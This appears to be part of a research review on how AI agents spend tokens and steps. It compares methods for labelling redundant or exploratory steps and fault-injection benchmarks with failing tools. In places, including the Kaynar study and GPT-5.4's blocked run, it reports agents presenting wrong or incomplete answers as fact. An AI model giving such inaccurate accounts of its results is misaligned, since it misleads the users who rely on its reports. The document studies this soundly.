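In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use across repeated coding runs. Eight models, all using the OpenHands scaffold, attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

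Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Success rates rose modestly from the cheapest runs to the second-cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked runs only by the number of tokens the model wrote, success rates fell among the runs with the most tokens. The agent may have given up or skipped its checks in some of the cheapest runs, and may have been stuck in some of the most expensive ones.

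The expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Bai and colleagues see this as a sign of inefficient searching. It could be, but an agent may have good reason to reopen a file it has changed, and a count of repeated views includes those cases (see the section on labelling individual steps).

In the same data, higher cost was clearly associated with lower success across tasks, but the relationship within tasks was much weaker and uneven. Task difficulty probably explains much of this difference, as it does for run length.

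These results measure tokens, not steps. The scaffold resends the conversation at every call, so token use in a long run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every step added the same amount of text, a run that used twice as many tokens would take only about 1.4 times as many steps, and one that used 30 times as many tokens would take about 5.5 times as many. The number of steps therefore probably varies less between runs than the number of tokens does.

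A run's token count also depends on when the agent reads a file. Suppose an agent makes 40 model calls and opens a file of 10,000 tokens. If it opens the file during the fifth call, the 35 later calls all include the file, which adds 350,000 tokens. If it opens the file during the thirty-fifth call, only five later calls include it, which adds 50,000. Both runs have the same number of steps and read the same file. Early reading looks wasteful by token count, even though the more successful agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study tended to read before they edited.

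Token counts aren't proportional to cost either, because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. Even so, this repeated text was the largest part of the bill in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work, from setup to final checks.

Some models consistently used more tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the models' ranking by token use was similar on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the tasks that no model solved than on those that all solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably detect when they can't solve a task.

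Repeated runs control for task difficulty but are expensive. Human difficulty ratings were a poor substitute in this data because they were a poor guide to how much work an agent would do. The rank correlation between experts' estimates of how long a fix would take and the tokens that agents used was only 0.32. On about 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average task expected to take over an hour.

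## Labelling individual steps as useful, exploratory or redundant

Bai and colleagues found that agents viewed the same file repeatedly more often in expensive coding runs, but a count of repeats can't show which views the agent needed. Some researchers therefore label each step of a run, using human annotators, fixed rules or a language model. The labels often differ for exploratory steps, mainly because some methods judge a step by how the run turned out and others by what the agent knew at the time.

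### The deletion test

In *Redundant or Necessary?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built RedundancyBench to test whether language models can spot redundant steps. They ran one agent model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, on τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Of the 278 runs, they kept the 200 successful ones. They inserted some artificial redundant steps because the fixed set of tools limited the kinds of redundancy that occurred naturally. The final set has over 8,000 steps, counting a tool call and its result as two steps.

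By their definition, a step in a successful run is redundant if the run would still succeed without it and with every other step unchanged. They distinguish four types:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Abnormal | makes a call that fails for an outside reason, such as a network error |
| Duplicated | repeats an earlier call with the same input and the same result |
| Incorrect | makes a call that is irrelevant or can't work, such as looking up a customer before it has the customer's ID |
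| Exploratory | makes a call that is part of its search but doesn't directly contribute to the result |

The first labels came from simple rules that flagged identical calls, error messages and calls missing from a reference solution. Six experts then corrected these labels and checked one another's work. Labelling a single run took about an hour, because whether a step mattered could depend on several much earlier steps.

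Language models did poorly at the same job. Hu and colleagues tested three models, giving them either a single step, a step with three neighbours on each side, or the whole run. The step-level score is F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are redundant with the share of redundant steps that the model flags. If a run has 8 redundant steps and a model flags 10 steps, 4 of them correctly, those shares are 40% and 50%, and F1 is 44%. The best reported average F1 was 24.88%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro when given neighbouring steps.

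That figure may be slightly too low. The step-level averages for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o are plain means of their airline, retail and telecom scores, but those for GPT-5.4 aren't. Calculated the same way, GPT-5.4's score with the whole run would be 28.8%, not the published 16.69%. Its scores also differed widely between domains, with 57% on telecom runs and only 8% on retail runs.

### Problems with deleting one step at a time

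The test keeps every later step as it was, so it can label a step that gathers information redundant even when the agent needed it. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, finds the reference number and cancels the flight. If we delete the lookup but keep the cancellation as recorded, the request still contains the right number and succeeds. Taken literally, the test makes the lookup redundant, although the agent couldn't have written the request without it. The annotators sensibly treat such lookups as necessary, so they aren't strictly applying the test. A proper test would delete the lookup and let the agent continue from there.

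Duplicate steps are a problem for the test even if we allow for what the agent needs to know. Suppose the agent reads the same fare rules twice but needs to read them only once. The test marks both reads as redundant because the agent could succeed without either one, but removing both would make it fail. The annotation guide avoids this by marking a call as redundant only if it repeats an earlier one.

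Deleting steps one at a time can fail to identify redundant ones. Suppose an agent flips a switch by mistake and then flips it back. Deleting either step leaves the switch in the wrong position, so both count as necessary, even though together they achieved nothing. To catch such pairs, we would have to delete groups of steps, and a run of 40 steps has about a trillion possible groups.

The exploratory type is the most serious problem for judging planning. In the guide's example, a customer asks to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent looks up both FA-1002 and FA-1003. The first lookup seems wasteful because the customer had named the flight. But the definition also covers the extra lookups an agent would need if the customer couldn't remember the flight number. In the earlier folder example, it would make opening any empty folder redundant, even for the careful searcher. An agent that starts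 with less information would therefore seem to waste more steps, however well it searched.

Two other rules in the guide lead annotators to label more steps as redundant. Annotators mark a step as redundant if they are unsure about it. They also mark a step as redundant if it contains one necessary call and one redundant call, even though deleting the step would also remove the necessary call.

These choices make the 24.88% harder to interpret, because a model loses points both for treating a sensible search as necessary and for missing an obvious duplicate. When Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the reference actions for the airline tasks, its score with the whole run rose from 12.5% to 24.4%, so most of the difficulty remained. All 200 runs succeeded, so the benchmark can't show whether failed runs have more redundancy. The runs also contain artificial steps, so it can't show how often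 agents waste steps in normal use.

### Separating neutral steps from harmful ones

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, use labels that leave more room for exploration. Five models attempted 200 tasks each, which gave 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. (A step here is one message from the agent, which is a turn in this report's terms.) The tasks come from four benchmarks: HotpotQA and GAIA, which involve finding information, BFCL, which involves calling functions, and τ²-bench. Each turn gets one of three labels:

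- **+1:** correct, and moves the task forward or reduces uncertainty.
- **0:** reasonable, but with little or unclear effect, such as exploration that leads nowhere or a call to a valid web page that happens to be down.
- **−1:** wrong or harmful, such as misreading a result or repeating a failed action without a real change of approach.

Two experts independently labelled every run and agreed on 89.1% of the turns. Cohen's kappa was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 53% of turns by chance.

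The annotators could also see labels suggested by three language models, which might have led them to choose the same labels. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of turns, which is lower but still good for such a subtle task.

Fan and colleagues instruct the judge models to label each step using only the information available up to that point. An agent that checks the wrong flight for a good reason therefore shouldn't lose credit when the flight turns out to be wrong. They also tell the judges that repeating a failed action unchanged typically lowers the label from 0 to −1. The labels can therefore distinguish a first failure from a third identical attempt, which a count of errors would not.

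The neutral label doesn't isolate exploration, because it also covers harmless repetition, such as restating a plan. Exploration can also get any of the three labels. An exhaustive search that the task requires gets +1, acceptable exploration gets 0, and redundant attempts get −1.

### What fills the longer failed runs

Failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of the four benchmarks. Multiplying the average lengths by the published share of each label gives a rough idea of what the turns consisted of:

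| Benchmark | Outcome | Turns | Correct | Neutral | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | success | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| HotpotQA | failure | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GAIA | success | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| GAIA | failure | 7.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| τ²-bench | success | 12.6 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| τ²-bench | failure | 15.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| BFCL | success | 11.5 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
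| BFCL | failure | 9.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Where failed runs were longer than successful ones, the increase in incorrect turns was greater than the whole difference in length. Neutral turns average less than one per run in every group, so exploration that led nowhere explains little of the extra length. BFCL is the exception to failed runs being longer, because its stopping rule cuts short the runs of agents that get confused and start talking.

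The number of incorrect turns partly reflects a labelling rule. After a mistake, every later turn that depends on it is also labelled −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. An agent that misreads a date on turn 2 and then uses the wrong date for eight turns, with no other mistakes, gets nine incorrect labels. Fan and colleagues conclude that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single wrong action. The rule makes this conclusion doubtful, because one early mistake can produce the same labels as many separate ones.

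A high share of correct turns isn't a reliable sign of good planning either. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct turns, because it tended to give up on hard tasks before making many mistakes.

### How well models judge the steps

The best of 20 judge models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of turns, compared with about 63% for labelling every turn correct. It found the first incorrect turn, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. These scores aren't comparable with the 24.88% F1 score on RedundancyBench, because F1 doesn't count correct labels on the many steps that are fine.

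Judges had the most trouble with neutral turns, which they often labelled as correct. Fan and colleagues report that judges also commonly confused acceptable exploration, redundant attempts and necessary exhaustive search. They explain that the value of a neutral turn often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. Judges who follow the rule against hindsight can't use that later evidence, so some of the confusion may come from the task rather than the judges.

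Step labels can still help to choose between runs. In one test, five judges picked the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. All five did better when they chose the run with the highest share of correct steps than when they chose the run with the most correct steps. Counting correct steps favours long runs, so this is weak evidence that extra length shouldn't earn credit by itself.

An agent can also label its own progress. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents write a short assessment before each action. During training, a positive assessment added 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracted 0.1. Qwen3-4B's success rate in the household simulation ALFWorld was 86.7% after ordinary training, 91.4% when the assessments only guided its actions, and 96.9% when they also counted as reward. Hindsight can't bias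 these labels, because the agent writes them before it knows what happens next. The higher success rates suggest that the labels contain useful information, but don't show that any particular label is right.

### Rules for spotting repetition

Rules are much cheaper than annotators and apply the same standard every time. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) present ToolPulse, software that flags signs of trouble in a coding agent's behaviour and sends the agent a short warning. They tested it on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models. A language model, Kimi K3, then reviewed many of the flags to judge whether each was justified in context.

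| Symptom | Rule | Flags judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Calling repetition | the same call with the same input three times in a row | not judged |
| Failure inertia | the same error twice within a few steps, with no change to the program or environment in between | 71% |
| Strategic fixation | three successive stretches of the run that look very similar in tools, inputs, output length and timing | 62% |
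| Functional cycle | the same sequence of action types three times in a row | 60% |
| Wandering flood | a search or read with unusually long output or running time | 25% |
| Blind command | an edit to a file that the agent hasn't viewed | not judged |

The rule based on what changed between two failures did best, and the rule for excessive exploration did worst. For exploration, Yang and colleagues first picked out searches and reads whose output length or running time was above the 95th percentile for that model and programming language. This threshold finds candidates even if every search was sensible, because some steps are always in the top 5%. Of the 3,191 candidates, the judge considered 799 excessive. Yang and colleagues didn't issue live warnings about exploration, because a task may require a broad search.

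The validity figures have limits too, because the judge saw up to three steps after each flag and could partly rely on hindsight. It was also a single language model, and work on AgentProcessBench suggests that exploration is especially hard for such judges to classify.

No threshold for repetition is obviously right, because a low one flags agents that are about to correct themselves and a high one lets stuck agents waste more steps. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues flagged two identical calls in a row. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated a call this way on three occasions and each time switched to a different call next without being warned, so they raised the threshold to three. The study of agents on BrowseComp-Plus had used two, Feng and colleagues reported streaks of three and five on phone apps, and MobileGym's simulator stopped a run at ten.

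Revisits need more allowance than immediate repeats, so Park and colleagues counted only a third visit to a map cell as a possible error. Repeated searches are even harder to label. ToolPulse treats three identical search queries in a row as repetition, but this rule misses an agent that rewords its query slightly each time. The new wording might improve the results or return the same useless ones, so we would have to compare them to find out.

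Rules based on errors can also interrupt good work. Programmers often trigger an error on purpose to reproduce a bug. In one pilot task, a tool needed to run tests was missing. The agent installed it when it received no warnings, but with warnings it first tried to write alternative code and installed the tool only after further failures.

Interrupting repetition barely changed how many bugs the agents fixed. Agents often changed their approach after a valid warning, for example after 91% of those about failure inertia, although some would surely have done so anyway. But they fixed 101 of 270 bugs without ToolPulse and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the style of warning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also showed strategic fixation almost twice as often per step as Qwen3.6-27B, yet fixed slightly more bugs without ToolPulse (38 against 35). A repetitive agent may be stuck because it doesn't understand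 the bug, and a warning about repetition doesn't explain the bug to it.

### Legitimate and wasteful retries

A better rule would take the cause of the error into account. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Agent GPA (goal, plan, action), a set of language-model judges that each score one aspect of a run. The judge for execution efficiency scores runs from 0 to 3. Its instructions treat a retry after a dropped connection or a timeout as appropriate, but five retries of the same malformed call as wasteful. They also allow checks that provide new information and penalise those that only repeat earlier work.

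This is close to the theory section's distinction between the unreliable server and the missing booking reference. The sentence about retries appeared only after an automatic optimiser rewrote the original instructions using examples of errors that people had found.

With hand-written instructions, the efficiency judge was very consistent. When it scored the same research runs five times, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.934 out of 1. But on a simplified three-level scale, its scores matched a human's on only 35.6% of the 59 test runs. It caught 93% of the efficiency errors that people had marked, so the problem was mostly in turning a list of errors into an overall score. Jia and colleagues suspect that it also lowered scores for errors unrelated to efficiency.

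### Finding the first wrong move

Labelling a web agent's steps is difficult partly because clicks are a poor measure of progress. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten websites that keep a hidden record of meaningful events, such as opening a product page or applying a filter, and of the information the agent has seen. Filling in a search box and pressing the button may take several interface steps but count as only one in this record.

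Counting only steps that changed the recorded state narrows the gap between UI-TARS and Claude. UI-TARS averaged 35.0 interface steps per task and Claude 14.3, but they averaged only 14.0 and 9.3 state-changing steps. Across the six agents tested, the correlation with success is about −0.68 for interface steps and only about −0.30 for state-changing steps. Some of the apparent link between short runs and success may therefore come from skill with the mouse and keyboard, though six agents are too few to establish much.

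The hidden record also makes it possible to line up a failed run with a successful run on the same task. Chung and colleagues look for the last state that both runs share before they part, and sort the next move into three kinds:

- **Wrong branch:** the runs take different actions, and neither is the final one.
- **Delayed finish:** the successful run completes the task, but the failed run carries on.
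- **Premature finish:** the failed run takes its final action, but the successful run keeps looking.

This method can detect when an agent stops too late, which lengthens a run, or too early, which shortens it. After missing the moment to finish, Fara and GUI-Owl used 48% of their extra actions to move between pages, while OpenAI's agent used 64% of its extra actions to open items.

The step where two runs diverge isn't always a mistake. For most agents, the first step on a wrong branch was usually to open the wrong item. But the websites deliberately include items that look identical in the search results and differ only on their own pages, so an agent choosing between them has to open one to learn more and may pick the wrong one by chance. Its mistake might come later, when it fails to go back.

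### One run, three verdicts

An invented run shows how much the choice of method matters. A customer asks an airline's agent to move their flight to Rome to the next day but doesn't give a booking reference. The tool for changing bookings needs dates in a particular format, which its description doesn't mention. The agent takes ten steps:

1. It looks up the customer and finds two bookings, A and B, with no destinations shown.
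2. It opens booking A, which is for Madrid.
3. It opens booking B, which is for Rome.
4. It searches for flights on the next day, and the server times out.
5. It repeats the search and gets a list of flights.
6. It requests the change, and an error says that the date format is wrong.
7. It sends the same request again and gets the same error.
8. It sends the same request a third time and gets the same error.
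9. It corrects the date, and the server accepts the change.
10. It opens booking B again to confirm the new date.

The labels below follow from the published rules, with ToolPulse's rules adapted from coding to bookings.

| Step | RedundancyBench | AgentProcessBench | ToolPulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up customer | necessary | +1 | no flag |
| 2. Open booking A | redundant | +1 or 0 | no flag |
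| 3. Open booking B | necessary | +1 | no flag |
| 4. Search, timeout | redundant | 0 | no flag |
| 5. Search again | necessary | +1 | no flag |
| 6. Request, wrong format | redundant | 0 | no flag |
| 7. Same request | redundant | −1 | flag |
| 8. Same request | redundant | −1 | flag |
| 9. Corrected request | necessary | +1 | no flag |
| 10. Confirm change | redundant | +1 or 0 | no flag |

The deletion test labels six of the ten steps redundant, while the other two methods fault only steps 7 and 8, where the agent ignored an error message explaining what to fix. The four steps that only the deletion test labels redundant (2, 4, 6 and 10) did not contribute to the final booking but were reasonable when the agent took them. Step 10 is debatable even under RedundancyBench's own guide, which has no category for checking finished work. Under Agent GPA's instructions, the retry in step 5 and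 the check in step 10 would be acceptable, but steps 7 and 8 would not.

The correct label for a step can change with what the agent knew, even if its actions stay the same. If the customer had said that the Rome flight was booking B, step 2 would have been redundant. RedundancyBench would give it the same label either way, and only a judge who read the customer's message would notice the difference. If the error in steps 6 and 7 had been "server busy, please try again", steps 7 and 8 would have been sensible retries. ToolPulse would still flag them, because its rule checks whether the error is the same, not whether the agent caused it.

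### Which signs of retrying are reliable

The most reliable sign of a redundant step is an identical call after an invalid-input error, with no relevant change in between. A program can detect this from the record if the error message is clear, and it is hard to think of a good reason for such a call. A long run of identical actions is also strong evidence of redundancy if the result stays the same each time. Repeated swipes down a list don't meet this condition because the result changes.

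A single repeat is much weaker evidence. The agent may be retrying after a temporary fault, and the pilot study of ToolPulse suggests that agents often move on without intervention after one repeat. Similar but not identical actions are weaker evidence still, since around 40% of ToolPulse's flags for cycles and fixation proved wrong in context.

We can't tell exploration from waste by the form of the action or by its result. Opening booking A was useful because the agent didn't yet know which booking was for Rome. To label that step, we need to know what the customer had said, what the agent had already seen, and what it could have learned from each of its options.

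An exact repeat of a successful read can still be useful if the agent's scaffold has condensed the earlier conversation, because the agent may be recovering text that it can no longer see. A full trajectory would show two identical reads of an unchanged file. To tell whether the agent still had the contents, a labeller would need a record of the text that the model received before the second read.

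## Experiments with failing and missing tools

When an agent makes ten calls after an error in an ordinary run, we often can't tell whether the error could be fixed or the task finished another way. In a fault-injection experiment, researchers introduce the fault themselves, so they know when it struck, what caused it and whether the task could still succeed. They can therefore interpret the later steps as attempts at recovery.

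### Five faults in solvable tasks

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi et al., 2026) presents ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Each task has one correct answer and usually comes with four tools. One task, for example, is to add up the calories in a meal. Language models wrote the tasks and tools, then altered the tools to introduce one of five faults. Automatic checks and five human reviewers confirmed that the agent could still reach the correct answer, for instance by retrying or by using another tool.

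The accuracy figures below are averages over twelve models, calculated from the published results:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | the result arrives in an unexpected form, such as with added units | 58% |
| Specification drift | the tool no longer matches its documentation | 42% |
| Execution failure | a valid call times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | several tools give incomplete or contradictory results | 32% |
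| Invocation error | the agent's input gets lost or changed on its way to the tool | 26% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. Tian and colleagues also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with the original, working tools, and accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher. Since the models and tasks were the same, the faults caused that gap. Differences between the table's rows are harder to interpret, because they added each fault only to tasks that suited it, and some of those tasks may have been harder even without the fault.

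### Retries and the call expansion ratio

After the first failed call, every model's most common response was to retry the same tool, which happened in 44% to 76% of cases. Models stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Doubao and GPT-4o both had high retry rates, but GPT-4o solved only 35.9% of the tasks. Tian and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the response suits the fault, not on whether the agent retries or switches tools. The rates don't show what agents would do without instructions, because the agents were told to retry a failed tool or use another one, and were allowed only one retry per failed tool unless they had a hint.

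Tian and colleagues tested whether more accurate models call tools more often. They used the call expansion ratio, *C*/*K*, where *C* is the number of tool calls in a run and *K* is the number of tools listed for the task. An agent that makes six calls on a four-tool task has a ratio of 1.5. Across the twelve models, the correlation between average ratio and accuracy was only +0.33. Doubao averaged 0.77, while GPT-4o averaged 0.95.

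Doubao's low ratio may look like efficiency, but the average includes its failed runs, and many of those ended early.

### Four ways to fail

Tian and colleagues sorted 8,130 failed runs using four signals: whether the final answer was valid, whether the agent kept using tools after the first error, how many calls it made after that error, and its call expansion ratio.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of failed runs |
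|---|---|---|
| Ineffective continuation | keeps making many calls but doesn't recover | 48.6% |
| Early abandonment | stops early or gives an invalid answer | 26.7% |
| Answer synthesis failure | uses the tools but draws the wrong answer from the results | 13.4% |
| Under-utilisation | uses too few of the tools | 11.3% |

Agents can therefore fail with too many steps after an error or with too few. Four models that each solved between 40% and 42% of the tasks failed in very different ways:

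| Model | Ineffective continuation | Early abandonment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 35% | 21% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 28% | 45% | 26% |

Early abandonment accounted for 58% of failures by Doubao, the most accurate model. Interrupting Qwen3-30B's unproductive calls might improve it, but the same change could make Doubao worse.

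The comparison between models is more reliable than the overall 48.6% share of ineffective continuation, because Tian and colleagues set their cut-offs at the medians, which were three calls after the first error and an expansion ratio of 1. Around half of the runs will be on the high side of a median however persistent the agents are. If every agent made twice as many calls, the medians would double too, and the share might not change.

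These cut-offs can also misclassify sensible work. Suppose a task lists four tools. The agent's first call times out, its retry works, and it then calls the other three tools but misreads the last result. It has made five calls, four of them after the error, for a ratio of 1.25. The four later calls and the ratio are both above the cut-offs, so the run would probably count as ineffective continuation, although the only retry succeeded. None of these runs were very long either, because agents had ten rounds per task with at most one action in each.

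### More steps or a better diagnosis

Tian and colleagues had five models retry the tasks they had failed in the 200-task subset. In one condition, the model got ten more rounds and a record of its failed attempt. In the other, it got a short description of what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while the descriptions raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 52% with extra rounds and 84% with a description.

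This is better evidence than the classification of failed runs, because the researchers chose what help each agent received. Most failures came from agents not recognising the fault, and extra steps alone rarely solved that. Even the small gain from extra rounds may be partly luck, since a second attempt at a failed task can only raise the score.

### Blocked tools in a large catalogue

In ToolBench-X, the agent can see all its tools from the start, but in *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) it has to find them first. Each of the benchmark's 327 retail tasks gives the agent a piece of information, such as an order number, and asks for another, such as the account that paid. Each working tool turns one or more pieces of information into a new one, so the agent has to chain tool calls together. Depending on the task, the shortest chain takes five to nine calls.

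The catalogue contains 1,665 tools: 185 ordinary working tools, 925 unreliable variants that careful agents can reject by reading their descriptions, and replacements for blocked tools. The agent can search by the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and sees up to 30 tools per search. It has 100 turns, and each search or tool call uses one.

Liu and colleagues computed the valid solution paths by working backwards from the requested information to the starting information. They could then check whether each call produced something that at least one valid path needed. In the main blocking test, they disabled tools so that only one or two paths remained. When a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent instead saw three replacements:

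- one that returns an error message;
- one that returns an absurd or irrelevant value with no error;
- one with a similar name but a different function, which its description states.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without blocking, around 30% in the standard blocking test, and 11.4% when the only remaining path was the longest one. When Liu and colleagues tested each kind of replacement separately, silently returning bad values did the most damage. Agents passed 42.2% of these values to a later tool as data, but never did this with an error message. A run in which an agent passes on a bad value this way contains no retries, and its later calls can look like normal progress.

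Run length was also a poor guide to success here. Without blocking, GPT-5.4 averaged 22.9 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 57.9, but their success rates were almost the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, 77.1%, and averaged 19.6 turns. Across all ten models, the correlation between the published averages for turns and accuracy was about +0.33.

### Getting back to a workable path

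Agents that failed had usually made some progress first. Without blocking, in 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made progress, then made a call that no valid path needed, and never made progress again. Across the four models analysed, the agent made progress again after such a call in only 3.0% of failed runs.

The 3.0% figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover after a wrong turn. An agent that took a wrong turn, returned to a valid path and solved the task would count as a success and be excluded. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the figure as a sign that agents rarely recover.

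Stronger evidence suggests that the failing agents could have changed course. In failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward before 78.0% of its unproductive calls without blocking and 71.1% with blocking. It tended to use tools from its latest searches and neglect useful ones it had found earlier.

Prompting agents to carry on didn't help much. When an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer under blocking, Liu and colleagues told it that the answer seemed wrong and asked it to keep exploring. They did this up to five times per run, but most models gained less than five percentage points.

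The models also ended their failed runs differently. These percentages leave out runs that failed because of formatting errors:

| Model | Usual ending | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | says it can't find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | keeps searching and never finds an answer | 90.8% | 85.1% |

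GPT-5.4 usually gave up even though its instructions said that every task had a solution. Liu and colleagues describe these endings as patterns of model families, but analysed only one model from each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's short, successful runs are a reason to doubt that endless searching is typical of Gemini models.

### A run that stopped too early

One of GPT-5.4's blocked runs shows how an agent can miss a chance to recover. An accounting team needed the account behind a purchase, and the only clue was the ID of a delivery attempt. After 25 steps, the agent had traced the purchase as far as a refund. It then took these steps:

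| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | looks up the payment authorisation for the refund | a valid ID |
| 27 | looks up the payment method for the authorisation | a valid ID |
| 28 | looks up the account for the payment method | an error: the service is "temporarily unavailable" |
| 29 | tries a tool with almost the same name | "aaabbbundefined" |
| 30 | gives its final answer | "aaabbbundefined" |

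The agent's first chance to change its approach came after step 28. But trying a similar tool was reasonable, because the error sounded temporary and the instructions recommended trying variants when a tool didn't help.

The clearer opportunity came after step 29. The result didn't look like an account reference, and programs often use "undefined" for a missing value, but the agent submitted it anyway. It had 70 steps left, and the design guaranteed that at least one path was still open. One valid path goes from the authorisation to the record that started the payment, and then to the account. If that path was open, the agent could have gone back to the ID from step 26 and found the account in two more calls.

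Gemini 3.5 Flash failed in the opposite way on a related task without blocking. The task started from the same delivery attempt and required the payment's authorisation code. The model found the order within four steps, then spent most of its remaining turns searching for tools. Its last three searches combined the order with an invoice, a receipt and billing, and found no tools. The run ended at the 100-step limit without an answer.

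### How many steps a fault adds

Neither benchmark reports how much longer a fault makes a run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this by comparing runs with one injected fault to fault-free runs by the same model on the same task. Six models attempted 24 tasks, such as managing files or booking travel, with a limit of 15 tool calls.

| Fault | Extra steps | Same final state as a fault-free run |
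|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 0.5 | 59.6% |
| Wrong value, no error | 0.6 | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 1.5 | 39.9% |
| Renamed input field | 1.9 | 59.2% |

A renamed field added the most steps but did little harm, which suggests that the agents generally used those steps to correct their calls. A missing tool added slightly fewer steps and did much more harm. An observer who saw only the trajectory lengths would probably have judged the renamed field to be the more harmful fault.

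The first row shows that even without a fault, two runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Without this baseline, differences that mostly came from chance would have been blamed on the faults. The number of extra steps is probably underestimated, because about a quarter of the runs with faults, and nearly a third of those with a renamed field, hit the limit of 15 calls.

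Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to change their next action but 9.3 points less likely to notice the problem. Both kinds of model recovered about equally often. A change of approach therefore doesn't prove that the agent understood what went wrong.

### Sensible and stubborn retries

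Injection lets researchers control the fault, but the agent still chooses its response. This makes results that compare different responses easy to misread. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, set some faults to clear on half of all retries and others never to clear. For the permanent faults, they grouped runs by how often the agent retried a call that had visibly failed:

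| Retries | Runs | Correct | Wrong answer given as fact | No answer or failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 2 | 84 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

Repeated retries seem to reduce success, and they certainly couldn't fix a permanent fault. But the difference in accuracy between the rows may come largely from the faults and not from the retries, because the rows contain different mixes of faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, no call had visibly failed, so those runs went into the first row. Agents that lacked permission to read a file had plenty of reason to retry and got the right answer only 6.6% of the time.

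The table also shows that a run with few retries isn't necessarily good. Agents gave false answers most often when they had retried at most once, typically because they didn't notice that the data they accepted was incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues treat an admission of failure as a much safer outcome than a false answer. In PlanBench-XL, where every task can be solved, the same admission counts as a failure.

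The researcher knows whether a retry could work, but the agent often has to guess, as in the theory section's examples. In GPT-5.4's blocked run, the fault was described as temporary in the error message, although a tool blocked in that way never recovers.

Counting calls to the same tool overstates how often agents repeat a failed action unchanged. In Kraishan's experiment, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, but they did so with identical input after only 0.8% to 1.8%. Most of these repeats therefore changed the input. Lee's 47% rate of returning to the same tool doesn't separate changed inputs from identical ones. Language-model judges don't solve the problem either. Kaynar and colleagues asked two of them to sort runs into categories such as retry loops and drifting off the task, and the judges chose the same category for only 67%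 of runs.

How often a retry is worthwhile also depends on the mix of faults, which the experimenter chooses. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix on problem reports from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. About 91% of the faults were permanent and fewer than 1% were one-off. With this mix, the average task score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. Users are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones, so the paper treats its mix as a stress test rather than a picture of everyday use. Agents that retry often would look worse under this mix than under one dominated by timeouts.

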